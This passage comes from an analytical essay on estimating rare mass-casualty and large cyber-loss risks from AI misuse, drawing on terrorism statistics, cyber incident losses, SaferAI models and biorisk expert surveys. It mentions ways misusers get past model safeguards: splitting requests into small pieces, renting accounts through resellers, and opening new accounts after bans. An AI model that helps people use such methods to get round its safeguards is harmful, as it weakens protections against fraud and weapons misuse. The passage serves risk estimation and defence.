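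This reply is weaker than it seems, though. The invented example works only because it includes groups at every level in between, in steadily falling numbers. If terrorism consisted of many small killers and a few enormous ones, with none in between, the record would probably have a gap or a bulge. Even if the curve is a mixture, Clauset and Woodard's forecast could still be right so long as the proportions of the groups stay the same. An analyst could then predict large attacks from small ones even if no group ever moved from small attacks to large ones.

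The statisticians who replied to Clauset and Woodard doubted that the proportions stay the same. Their replies were published as *Discussion of “Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events”*. Gill (2013) objected that terrorism from 1968 to 2007 was not one stable process. Home-grown terrorism declined in Western Europe, appeared in Eastern Europe after the Soviet collapse and grew in India. He also compared the distributions of deaths in four datasets of attacks and thought they differed too much for one curve to fit them all. Such datasets leave out most plots that police stopped or plotters abandoned, so they may miss attempts at mass killing that failed early.

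White (2013) thought that different processes for different levels and types of terrorism were already implicit in the model, because it fits the tail separately. He used American presidents to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from rare events. In 1902, an analyst looking back over forty years in which three presidents were assassinated would have expected five more assassinations in the twentieth century, but only one occurred.

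Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true chance of a catastrophe. The method's 90 per cent intervals should have contained that value in 90 per cent of runs. They roughly did so in four of six set-ups, but in the other two they contained it only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. The published intervals probably understate the uncertainty about large attacks.

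Clauset and colleagues also concluded in their 2007 study that less severe attacks had become relatively more common while the frequency of major ones had not changed, which counts against forecasting large attacks from small ones. Attacks in the severe tail came about every seven days on average from 1977 to 1997 and about every five from 1998 to 2006, a difference well within the year-to-year variation. Part of the shift comes from record-keeping, because the database began to include many more domestic attacks in 1998. Clauset and Woodard found that the share of attacks killing at least ten people held steady at about 8 per cent from 1998 to 2007. The evidence that small and large attacks rise and fall together therefore comes mainly from a single decade.

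### Who is missing from the terrorism data

The more serious limit is who the data covers. The database records violence meant to create fear for political purposes. It excludes fraudsters, ransomware crews and state biological weapons programmes, and its analysts counted only attacks that hurt or killed somebody. A broader collection that Clauset and Woodard used as a check includes some massacres and criminal killings. Its second-largest attack, after September 11, is the murder of 1,180 Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in 1994. Even that collection contains only people who had already turned to violence.

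The terrorism record therefore gives no support for a sharp line between terrorists who kill five people and terrorists who kill five hundred, which weakens one boundary that a believer in separate populations might draw. In real life, the violent individuals and mass-casualty groups in the mixture model may differ only by degree. A developer that finds users planning bombings should count them as evidence about larger bombings. The analysis includes no fraudsters, so it can't test whether a boundary separates all of these people from those who commit fraud. It also doesn't extend far beyond the death tolls on record. A pandemic that killed 100,000 people would be about 36 times as deadly as the attack on New York, and it would come from weapons that account for 0.2 per cent of the attacks.

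### Cyber losses by actor

Of the three fields, only cyber attacks have records that include both everyday criminals and states. Deaths from these attacks are too rare to compare, so the table gives financial losses. It lists some of the costliest or most disruptive incidents and, for comparison, one accident.

| Incident | Responsible | Apparent aim | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Russian military intelligence | Damage to Ukraine | $10 billion |
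| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | Nobody: a faulty software update | None | $5.4 billion |
| WannaCry, 2017 | North Korea | Apparently ransom money | About $4 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | Ransomware criminals | Money | $3.1 billion |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | A group calling itself Scattered Lapsus$ Hunters claimed it | Apparently money | £1.9 billion, about $2.5 billion |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Ransomware criminals | Money | No reliable total; $4.4 million ransom |

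These figures measure different things. The White House estimated NotPetya's worldwide losses. UnitedHealth, which owns Change Healthcare, counted only its own costs for 2024, not those of the hospitals and pharmacies that went unpaid for weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that rates cyber events, counted the losses of Jaguar Land Rover and its suppliers, but only in Britain. The insurer Parametrix estimated what the CrowdStrike outage cost the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Estimates for WannaCry vary several-fold.

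The table supports the third premise only weakly. States caused the two costliest attacks, but the gap is small. The worst criminal attack cost about a third as much as NotPetya, and a full count of Change Healthcare's customers would narrow the difference. The security company Emsisoft estimated that another criminal campaign, the Clop gang's 2023 theft of data through the file-transfer program MOVEit, cost about $10 billion, which would put criminals level with the Russian military. Emsisoft's method was crude, though, because it multiplied the number of victims by an average cost per stolen record.

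The profit motive limits how many people a fraudster would want to kill, but it hardly limits how much money a victim can lose. UnitedHealth paid its attackers $22 million and lost about 140 times as much. The criminals did not bear that loss, and a larger one would have given the company more reason to pay. The most disruptive attacks can lead to some restraint. After the Colonial Pipeline attack cut off much of the fuel supply to the American east coast, the gang responsible said it had only wanted money, and it shut down within days as American authorities pursued it. Its shutdown did not prevent the attack on UnitedHealth's subsidiary Change Healthcare three years later.

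The large criminal attacks also began the same way as small ones. The intruders at Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare used stolen login details for remote-access systems that did not require a second proof of identity. Criminals routinely break into small firms this way. These losses were enormous because Colonial moved almost half of the east coast's fuel and Change Healthcare processed about 15 billion medical transactions a year. Bellamy's rule about hazards of the same type fits these attacks, so if ransomware attacks double and criminals choose their victims as before, an insurer should expect about twice as many billion-dollar losses.

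Another reason NotPetya and WannaCry became so expensive is that both spread by themselves, using a hacking tool that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Russian state hackers planted NotPetya in Ukrainian accounting software, and within hours it had crippled the Danish shipping company Maersk and the American drug maker Merck. WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries but earned its makers only about $140,000 in the first months. Neither government behind the attacks had an obvious reason to want such large losses in so many countries. Criminals could release a similar program, and the CrowdStrike outage involved no attacker.

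Everyday criminals cause a good part of the largest financial losses, which goes against the third premise, that the worst outcomes come almost wholly from actors who set out to cause them. An insurer would therefore be right to use ordinary ransomware claims to estimate how often to expect a loss of several billion dollars.

A frequency-severity curve for deaths from cyberattacks would rest on a handful of cases, so nobody could confidently extend it to thousands of deaths. In one such case, King's College Hospital in London said in 2025 that a delayed blood test result during a ransomware attack on its laboratory supplier had contributed to a patient's death.

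## Which parts of a tail estimate everyday misuse data can supply

Ordinary ransomware claims help an insurer to estimate the chance of a billion-dollar loss because the same kind of criminal, using the same methods, causes both. Scammers and would-be mass killers have less in common. They may well use the same AI model, though, so records of one could supply part of an estimate about the other. To find out which part, an analyst can split the yearly rate of severe harm from one actor type into five factors:

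Severe incidents a year = number of actors × attempts per actor × chance of getting past the AI's safeguards × chance of success with the AI's help × share of successes severe enough to count

| Factor | What everyday records can supply | What an analyst needs from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | How many fraudsters and hackers there are | How many people or groups want mass death |
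| Attempts per actor | How often thieves try | How often such groups try, which depends on intent |
| Chance of getting past safeguards | Methods that work, and how quickly developers notice them | How often the stricter filters on weapons questions fail |
| Chance of success with AI's help | What a model can do for a criminal in practice | Hands-on skill and access to materials |
| Share of successes severe enough | Money lost, for cyberattacks | How lethal the weapon is, and how well doctors and officials respond |

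A fraudster never has to obtain a virus, so fraud records contain nothing about how hard that is.

The formula leaves out attackers who fail to get past the safeguards and go ahead without AI. An attacker might have a 1 per cent chance of success without AI and a 4 per cent chance with it. If the attacker gets past the safeguards a quarter of the time, the overall chance of success is 1.75 per cent. If that happens half the time, it is 2.5 per cent. Doubling the bypass rate therefore raises the risk from this attacker by only about 43 per cent.

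### Successes and attempts

We can't tell from a rise in fraud incidents alone whether people are making more attempts or succeeding more often. In the second invented country, opportunists cause 10,000 incidents a year, say from 100,000 attempts. The year after a new model comes out, they cause 20,000. Twice as many people may have taken up fraud, which would not make the mass-casualty groups more dangerous. Or each attempt may have become twice as likely to work, in which case the groups' attempts might work more often too.

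An analyst needs the number of attempts to tell whether the success rate changed. If attempts also doubled, the rate is still 10 per cent. If they stayed at 100,000, the rate rose to 20 per cent, and that many attempts would let the analyst measure it to within about 2 per cent of its value. An analyst who thinks the other types share this factor should then raise the estimate for them too. The likelihood splits into a separate part for each type only if the types have no factor in common.

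Most public records miss failed attempts. The FBI counts complaints, and few people complain about a scam they saw through. SaferAI's *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* describes the same gap in hacking, where attackers mainly publicise their successes, victims often keep quiet, and figures for the chance of success at each step of an attack are rare. AI developers have better data on attempts because their logs include refused requests, but they usually cannot tell whether someone who got an answer went on to commit a crime.

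### Candidates for a shared factor

Model capability is the clearest candidate because everyone uses the same model. Developers can test it before release without misuse records, but the records help them check whether abilities that appear in tests matter to criminals. Sometimes those abilities don't matter. Lukošiūtė and Swanda point to a decade of research on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a vision system misreads them. More than 7,700 papers on the subject cite one early article, yet Lukošiūtė and Swanda found a striking lack of documented cases in which an attacker did harm this way.

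Misuse records also cover only the models that criminals manage to use. Every hacking case in Anthropic's September report involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The company found no malicious hacking on Fable or Mythos, which have extra safeguards, so its cases can't show what a hacker could do with those two.

The speed of adoption depends more on the task. ChatGPT could write fluent phishing emails when it was released in November 2022, but the FBI saw no notable rise in phishing in 2023. Another count of phishing fell suddenly that spring, after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what held phishers back. Their evidence is early, and the FBI has since recorded a great deal of AI-related fraud.

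They give four reasons why attackers take up an AI tool: it cuts costs, lets them reach many more victims, needs little expertise or helps them evade defences. The first two appeal to a fraudster, but a group planning a single massacre would care more about needing less expertise, so how quickly fraudsters adopt a tool is weak evidence about how soon the group would. Adoption does seem to spread quickly among people doing similar work, as it did with largely autonomous hacking.

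Ways of getting around access controls are probably the most widely shared factor. The resellers that rented accounts to both romance scammers and virologists would presumably rent them to a terrorist too, knowingly or not. Each reseller a developer finds while investigating fraud is therefore a route that anyone it has banned could use.

Everyday misuse data can only partly show how long an attempt at mass killing would go undetected. Suspected members of the ShinyHunters collective used one stolen AI access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. From many cases like this, a developer can measure how long misuse goes on before anyone stops it. But fraud and hacking generate a lot of traffic, as the dating-app studio did, and a group that needs 200 answers about one pathogen would generate far less for anyone to notice.

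### Carrying a finding from one population to another

In 2011 the computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim published formal conditions for using a cause-and-effect finding from one population in another. One of their examples is an experiment in Los Angeles whose results officials want to apply in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works differently at different ages, the overall result from Los Angeles will be wrong for New York. The officials can correct it by taking the effect at each age in Los Angeles and weighting it by the number of New Yorkers of that age:

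P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z), summed over all values of z

Here y is the outcome, z is age, and do(x) means somebody imposed treatment x rather than observing who received it. The asterisk marks the new population.

To check whether the formula applies, Pearl and Bareinboim draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every point where the two populations might differ. The formula is valid if, among people with the same treatment and the same z, none of the marked differences affects the outcome. Three things must then be true in practice:

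1. The treatment has the same effect on people of the same age in both cities.
2. The officials know the ages of New Yorkers.
3. The experiment included people of every age found in New York.

If people in New York respond differently for a reason nobody has measured, reweighting won't help, and the officials have to run an experiment there.

The chance of getting past safeguards is a good test case. Suppose nine in ten everyday misusers ask openly, which works 10 per cent of the time, and the rest split the request into small pieces, which works 40 per cent of the time. Their overall bypass rate is 13 per cent. If eight in ten members of mass-casualty groups would split their requests, the same success rates would give those groups a bypass rate of 34 per cent.

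That figure fails the first condition, because safeguards against weapons questions are stricter than those against fraud. A model is unlikely to refuse to write an affectionate message, even for a scammer. The topic of a request therefore affects the outcome directly, however the user words it. The analyst could add topic to z, but would then need bypass rates for weapons questions. Fraudsters don't ask those questions, so the third condition would fail.

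The analyst also can't assume that the rate for weapons is simply lower, so that filters letting through a tenth as many requests would cut it from 34 per cent to 3.4 per cent. A trained virologist can give a believable reason for asking, which a novice can't, and a group that has planned for years will keep trying. Suppose a filter fails on one weapons question in 100, and each question also carries a 1 in 25 chance that the developer bans the account. About one account in five would get an answer before the ban, and someone who opened three accounts in turn would have nearly an even chance of getting one.

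Everyday misuse data is more useful for identifying methods than for estimating rates. An Iranian phisher and a Yemeni rocket-building cell both found that splitting a request into pieces helped, so a developer should expect weapons researchers to try it. The developer's testers can then use the method on weapons questions and measure how often it works.

Estimating the chance of success with AI's help raises a similar problem, even where the safeguards are identical. A model might double a novice's chance of breaking into a network from 10 to 20 per cent, but it cannot double the chance of a professional who already succeeds 60 per cent of the time. An analyst has to decide whether to carry over the ratio, the ten-point difference or neither, and the fraud log cannot show which is right.

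### A doubling and a hundredfold doubt

In the second invented country, mass-casualty groups cause 0.02 incidents a year. That rate could come from ten groups that each have a 1 in 50 chance of making an attempt in a year, with one attempt in ten doing enough harm to be logged. Suppose everyday records show that a new model has doubled attackers' chance of success, and that this finding also holds for the groups. Their rate, λ, then rises to 0.04.

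Nobody in the country knows that there are ten groups, however. There might be one or a hundred.

| Number of groups | λ before the model | λ after | One group incident above 10,000 after the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.004 | Every 25,000 years |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | Every 2,500 years |
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Every 250 years |

Measuring the shared factor more precisely does little to narrow this range. Suppose the analyst thought, before looking at the everyday records, that the model could multiply the chance of success by anything from one to four. Combining that fourfold range with the hundredfold range for the number of groups gives a range of about 120-fold, if the two quantities are independent and normally distributed on a log scale. If the records then show that the multiplier is exactly two, the range falls only to 100-fold.

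The doubling still matters, because it makes a mass-casualty incident twice as likely whichever row of the table is right. The number of groups cancels out when we compare the country with and without the model. A regulator could therefore learn a lot from everyday records about which of two models adds more risk, provided that the effect carries over to attempts at mass killing.

An absolute limit on risk is different, because everyday records alone can't show whether a model meets it. Suppose the regulator forbids any model that adds more than 1 in 1,000 a year to the rate of incidents above 10,000. The new model adds 1 in 5,000 and passes if there are ten groups, but it adds 1 in 500 and fails if there are a hundred. The everyday records would be the same in both cases.

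A better model could also lead to more attempts, since people who had given up on an idea might reconsider it. In that case, even the comparison would understate the added risk. Everyday data could also overstate that risk, because fraudsters respond to profits and the groups do not.

### SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios

SaferAI's December 2025 models come closest to putting this split into practice, since they multiply the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage. The starting values came from police, security companies and past cases, mostly from before criminals used AI much. To estimate the total with AI, a Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly drew random values from the experts' ranges and multiplied them.

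| Tier | Scenarios | Effect of the AI models of autumn 2025 on expected losses |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | Redirecting invoice payments through phishing | Largest increase of the nine |
| OC2, lone professionals | Stealing data with bought passwords; selling stolen logins | Increase; the data thieves attack more often but succeed no more often |
| OC3, criminal groups | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | Increase for the first two, decrease for large firms |
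| OC4, leading state groups | Cutting off a regional power network; cutting off a much larger one | Increase for both |
| OC5, the most capable states | Spying on a defence contractor | Decrease |

The two decreases are probably not real. Language models simulating experts supplied the estimates for eight of the nine scenarios. Their responses raised the possibility that AI tools hinder skilled attackers, and their ranges were also narrower than those of the starting values. Cutting off the long upper tail of a range lowers its average even if AI has changed nothing.

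Nine of the 43 human experts invited took part, and they worked on one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, the simulated experts came within 6 per cent of the humans on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, their estimates were up to 70 per cent lower. The humans also disagreed with each other much more about quantities. The paper notes that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed one, but it also fits the division between shared and unshared factors, since the number of people who will attack is harder to judge than how much a tool will help them.

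Such a figure quickly becomes guesswork, as with the number of ransomware groups. The researchers started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware supplied by its makers. They assumed that about 200 were groups of around ten people, that 40 per cent of those attacked firms of the right size, and that 40 per cent of those both stole and encrypted data. They then took the 29 per cent that break in through software flaws. That leaves about ten groups, with a plausible range from one to 40.

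Even for ransomware, one of the best-documented criminal trades, with leaked chat logs, court cases and public lists of victims, the range is fortyfold. For apocalyptic groups, there is no figure like the 700 to start from.

SaferAI's method has particular trouble with kinds of attackers who do not exist yet. One example in the paper is unskilled hackers attacking the control systems of a uranium plant. No unskilled hacker has done this, so the starting number of attackers is zero, and multiplying it by any factor for AI help still gives zero. The researchers say that choosing a realistic number in such cases is a different problem from estimating a change. A novice who makes a pathogen with AI's help would present the same difficulty.

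The models also count harm only in dollars, for simplicity, though the paper acknowledges that attacks on infrastructure can kill people. None of the nine scenarios has an attacker who wants deaths. In the larger power-cut scenario, about a million customers lose electricity, and the state behind the attack limits the damage to avoid retaliation. The results can help a bank or an electricity company, but they don't cover mass-casualty attackers.

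The models also leave out the chance of getting past safeguards. They assume that attackers have full use of an AI system, because determined users can still get round the restrictions or download a model without any. The researchers expect this chance to matter more as safeguards improve. In biology, where filters are already stricter, a model that left it out would probably overstate the risk from novices.

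### Expert estimates of human-caused epidemics

Luca Righetti's 2025 report for GovAI estimates the rate of mass-casualty attackers in one scenario, in which a single person or very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. His model has six parameters: how many people there are of each type, what share could make a virus, what share the authorities would stop, what share would try in a given year, how likely an attack is to become an epidemic, and how many people would die.

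| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | People with a first degree in science or technology | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Would try in a year, without AI | 0.3 in a million | 0.03 in a million | 0.01 in a million |
| Would try in a year, with AI | 0.3 in a million | 0.06 in a million | 0.02 in a million |

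The "with AI" rows describe a hypothetical system that coaches people through laboratory work and helps them plan an attack. Righetti puts the chance of such an epidemic at 0.15 per cent a year without the system and about 1 per cent a year with it, assuming no new safeguards. The number of people who could carry out an attack rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the risk rises only sevenfold because most of the people the system would newly enable belong to types that he thinks are less likely to try.

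Righetti also assumes that AI doubles the share of people without doctorates who would try. He therefore treats intent as partly a shared factor, at least in the sense that more people try when a model is more helpful.

The rates of trying are the weakest numbers in the table. They come from case studies and judgement, and nobody could check them by observation. At 0.3 attempts per million biologists a year, all 150,000 biologists together would produce one attempt about every 22 years. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the risk without AI runs from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent a year, a seventyfold spread that is ten times as wide as the effect he attributes to AI.

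Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting world events, reviewed the report and gave their own figures. Their median estimates were 0.1 per cent a year without AI and 0.6 per cent with it. Their agreement with the report offers only limited reassurance, because people who have seen a finished estimate tend to stay close to it. SaferAI raises the same concern about the experts who reviewed its models.

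Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) ran a larger survey, of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top general forecasters, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. They asked for the chance of an epidemic in 2028 with any human cause and more than 100,000 deaths.

| Condition | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
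| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards in the last row are closed models with protection against jailbreaking (users' tricks for getting round a model's rules) and a legal duty for companies that sell synthetic DNA to check customers and orders. Everyday misuse data would help with the protection against jailbreaking but not with DNA orders, which depend on access to materials.

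The survey shows that evidence can correct one half of an estimate much faster than the other. Most participants thought AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but a test of OpenAI's o3 model found that it had already done so by April 2025. Running that test was enough to show that the experts were wrong by years about a shared factor. If they were equally wrong about the 0.3 per cent, it might take centuries of epidemic data to show it. For anyone who trusts their reasoning, the estimate to use is now 1.5 per cent, since its condition has been true for more than a year.

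The survey's 0.3 per cent is close to Righetti's 0.15 per cent, but this is only weak confirmation, because he worked on both studies and the survey covered more kinds of attacker. Estimates from independent groups can differ more. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reproduces results from a 2022 forecasting tournament that asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period. The median superforecaster put the probability at 0.25 per cent by 2030 and 1.5 per cent by 2050, while the median subject expert put it at 1.22 and 8 per cent. These fivefold gaps remained after the participants had debated the question.

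The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* tried to connect laboratory results to these forecasts by following up the trial in which novices attempted virus-making tasks with and without AI. Superforecasters had predicted the trial's result more accurately than specialists in biosecurity or virology. After learning the result, most participants slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, and their forecasts moved closer together.

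The participants also judged that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Discounting the effect this way is sensible because laboratory skill is only one barrier, and many of the people who could cause an outbreak already have it. But the twofold increase and the starting risk it multiplies are both judgements.

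### Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates

Expert surveys base their numbers for rare attackers on opinion. Millett and Snyder-Beattie estimated the yearly chance that an engineered disease would cause human extinction in three ways, two of which start from records.

| Method | Source of the rate | Chance of extinction a year |
|---|---|---|
| Survey at a 2008 conference | Participants' opinions | About 1 in 4,600, from a median of 2% by 2100 |
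| Dangerous pathogen research | An earlier study of laboratory accidents | 1 in 60 million to 1 in 1.25 million |
| Power law for bioterrorism | Lists of past attacks | 1 in 700,000 |
| Power law for war | 97 wars from 1820 to 1997 | 1 in 2 million |

The highest figure is more than 10,000 times the lowest. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the survey informal and its answers probably unreliable, and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

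Their second method provides little evidence about attackers, because its rate for malicious scientists is copied from the rate for accidents. It starts with an estimate by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that accidents in American research on potential pandemic viruses have a 0.002 to 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a pandemic. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, which Gryphon Scientific had judged about as serious a risk as accidents, then multiplied by four to cover other countries. The result is a 0.016 to 0.8 per cent chance of a pandemic each year. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would end in extinction, a figure they describe as somewhat arbitrary.

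The bioterrorism calculation, which gives the 1 in 700,000, does use a record of deliberate acts. It assumes one attack a year, based on 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014 and 24 biocrimes between 1990 and 2015. Other counts consulted for the estimate ranged from 0.35 to 3.5 a year. *From pandemics to preparedness* (2025), a review of biological threats, cites 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents from 1970 to 2019, or about two every three years. Using that rate would lower the estimated risk of extinction by a third.

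The assumed shape of the curve matters much more. If Millett and Snyder-Beattie's exponent were 0.6 instead of 0.5, each tenfold increase in deaths would make an attack four times rarer instead of three. Over the whole range up to five billion deaths, that would cut the estimated risk about ninefold.

The yearly rate also counts hoaxers and cults together. An estimate by actor type would use a much lower rate, perhaps the 0.016 a year for apocalyptic groups that attacked or planned to, which is about sixty times lower than one a year. It would also need a much flatter curve, because an attack by such a group is far more likely to be enormous than the average entry on a list full of hoaxes. The lower rate would reduce the estimate and the flatter curve would raise it, and two groups in 125 years are too few to tell which effect is larger.
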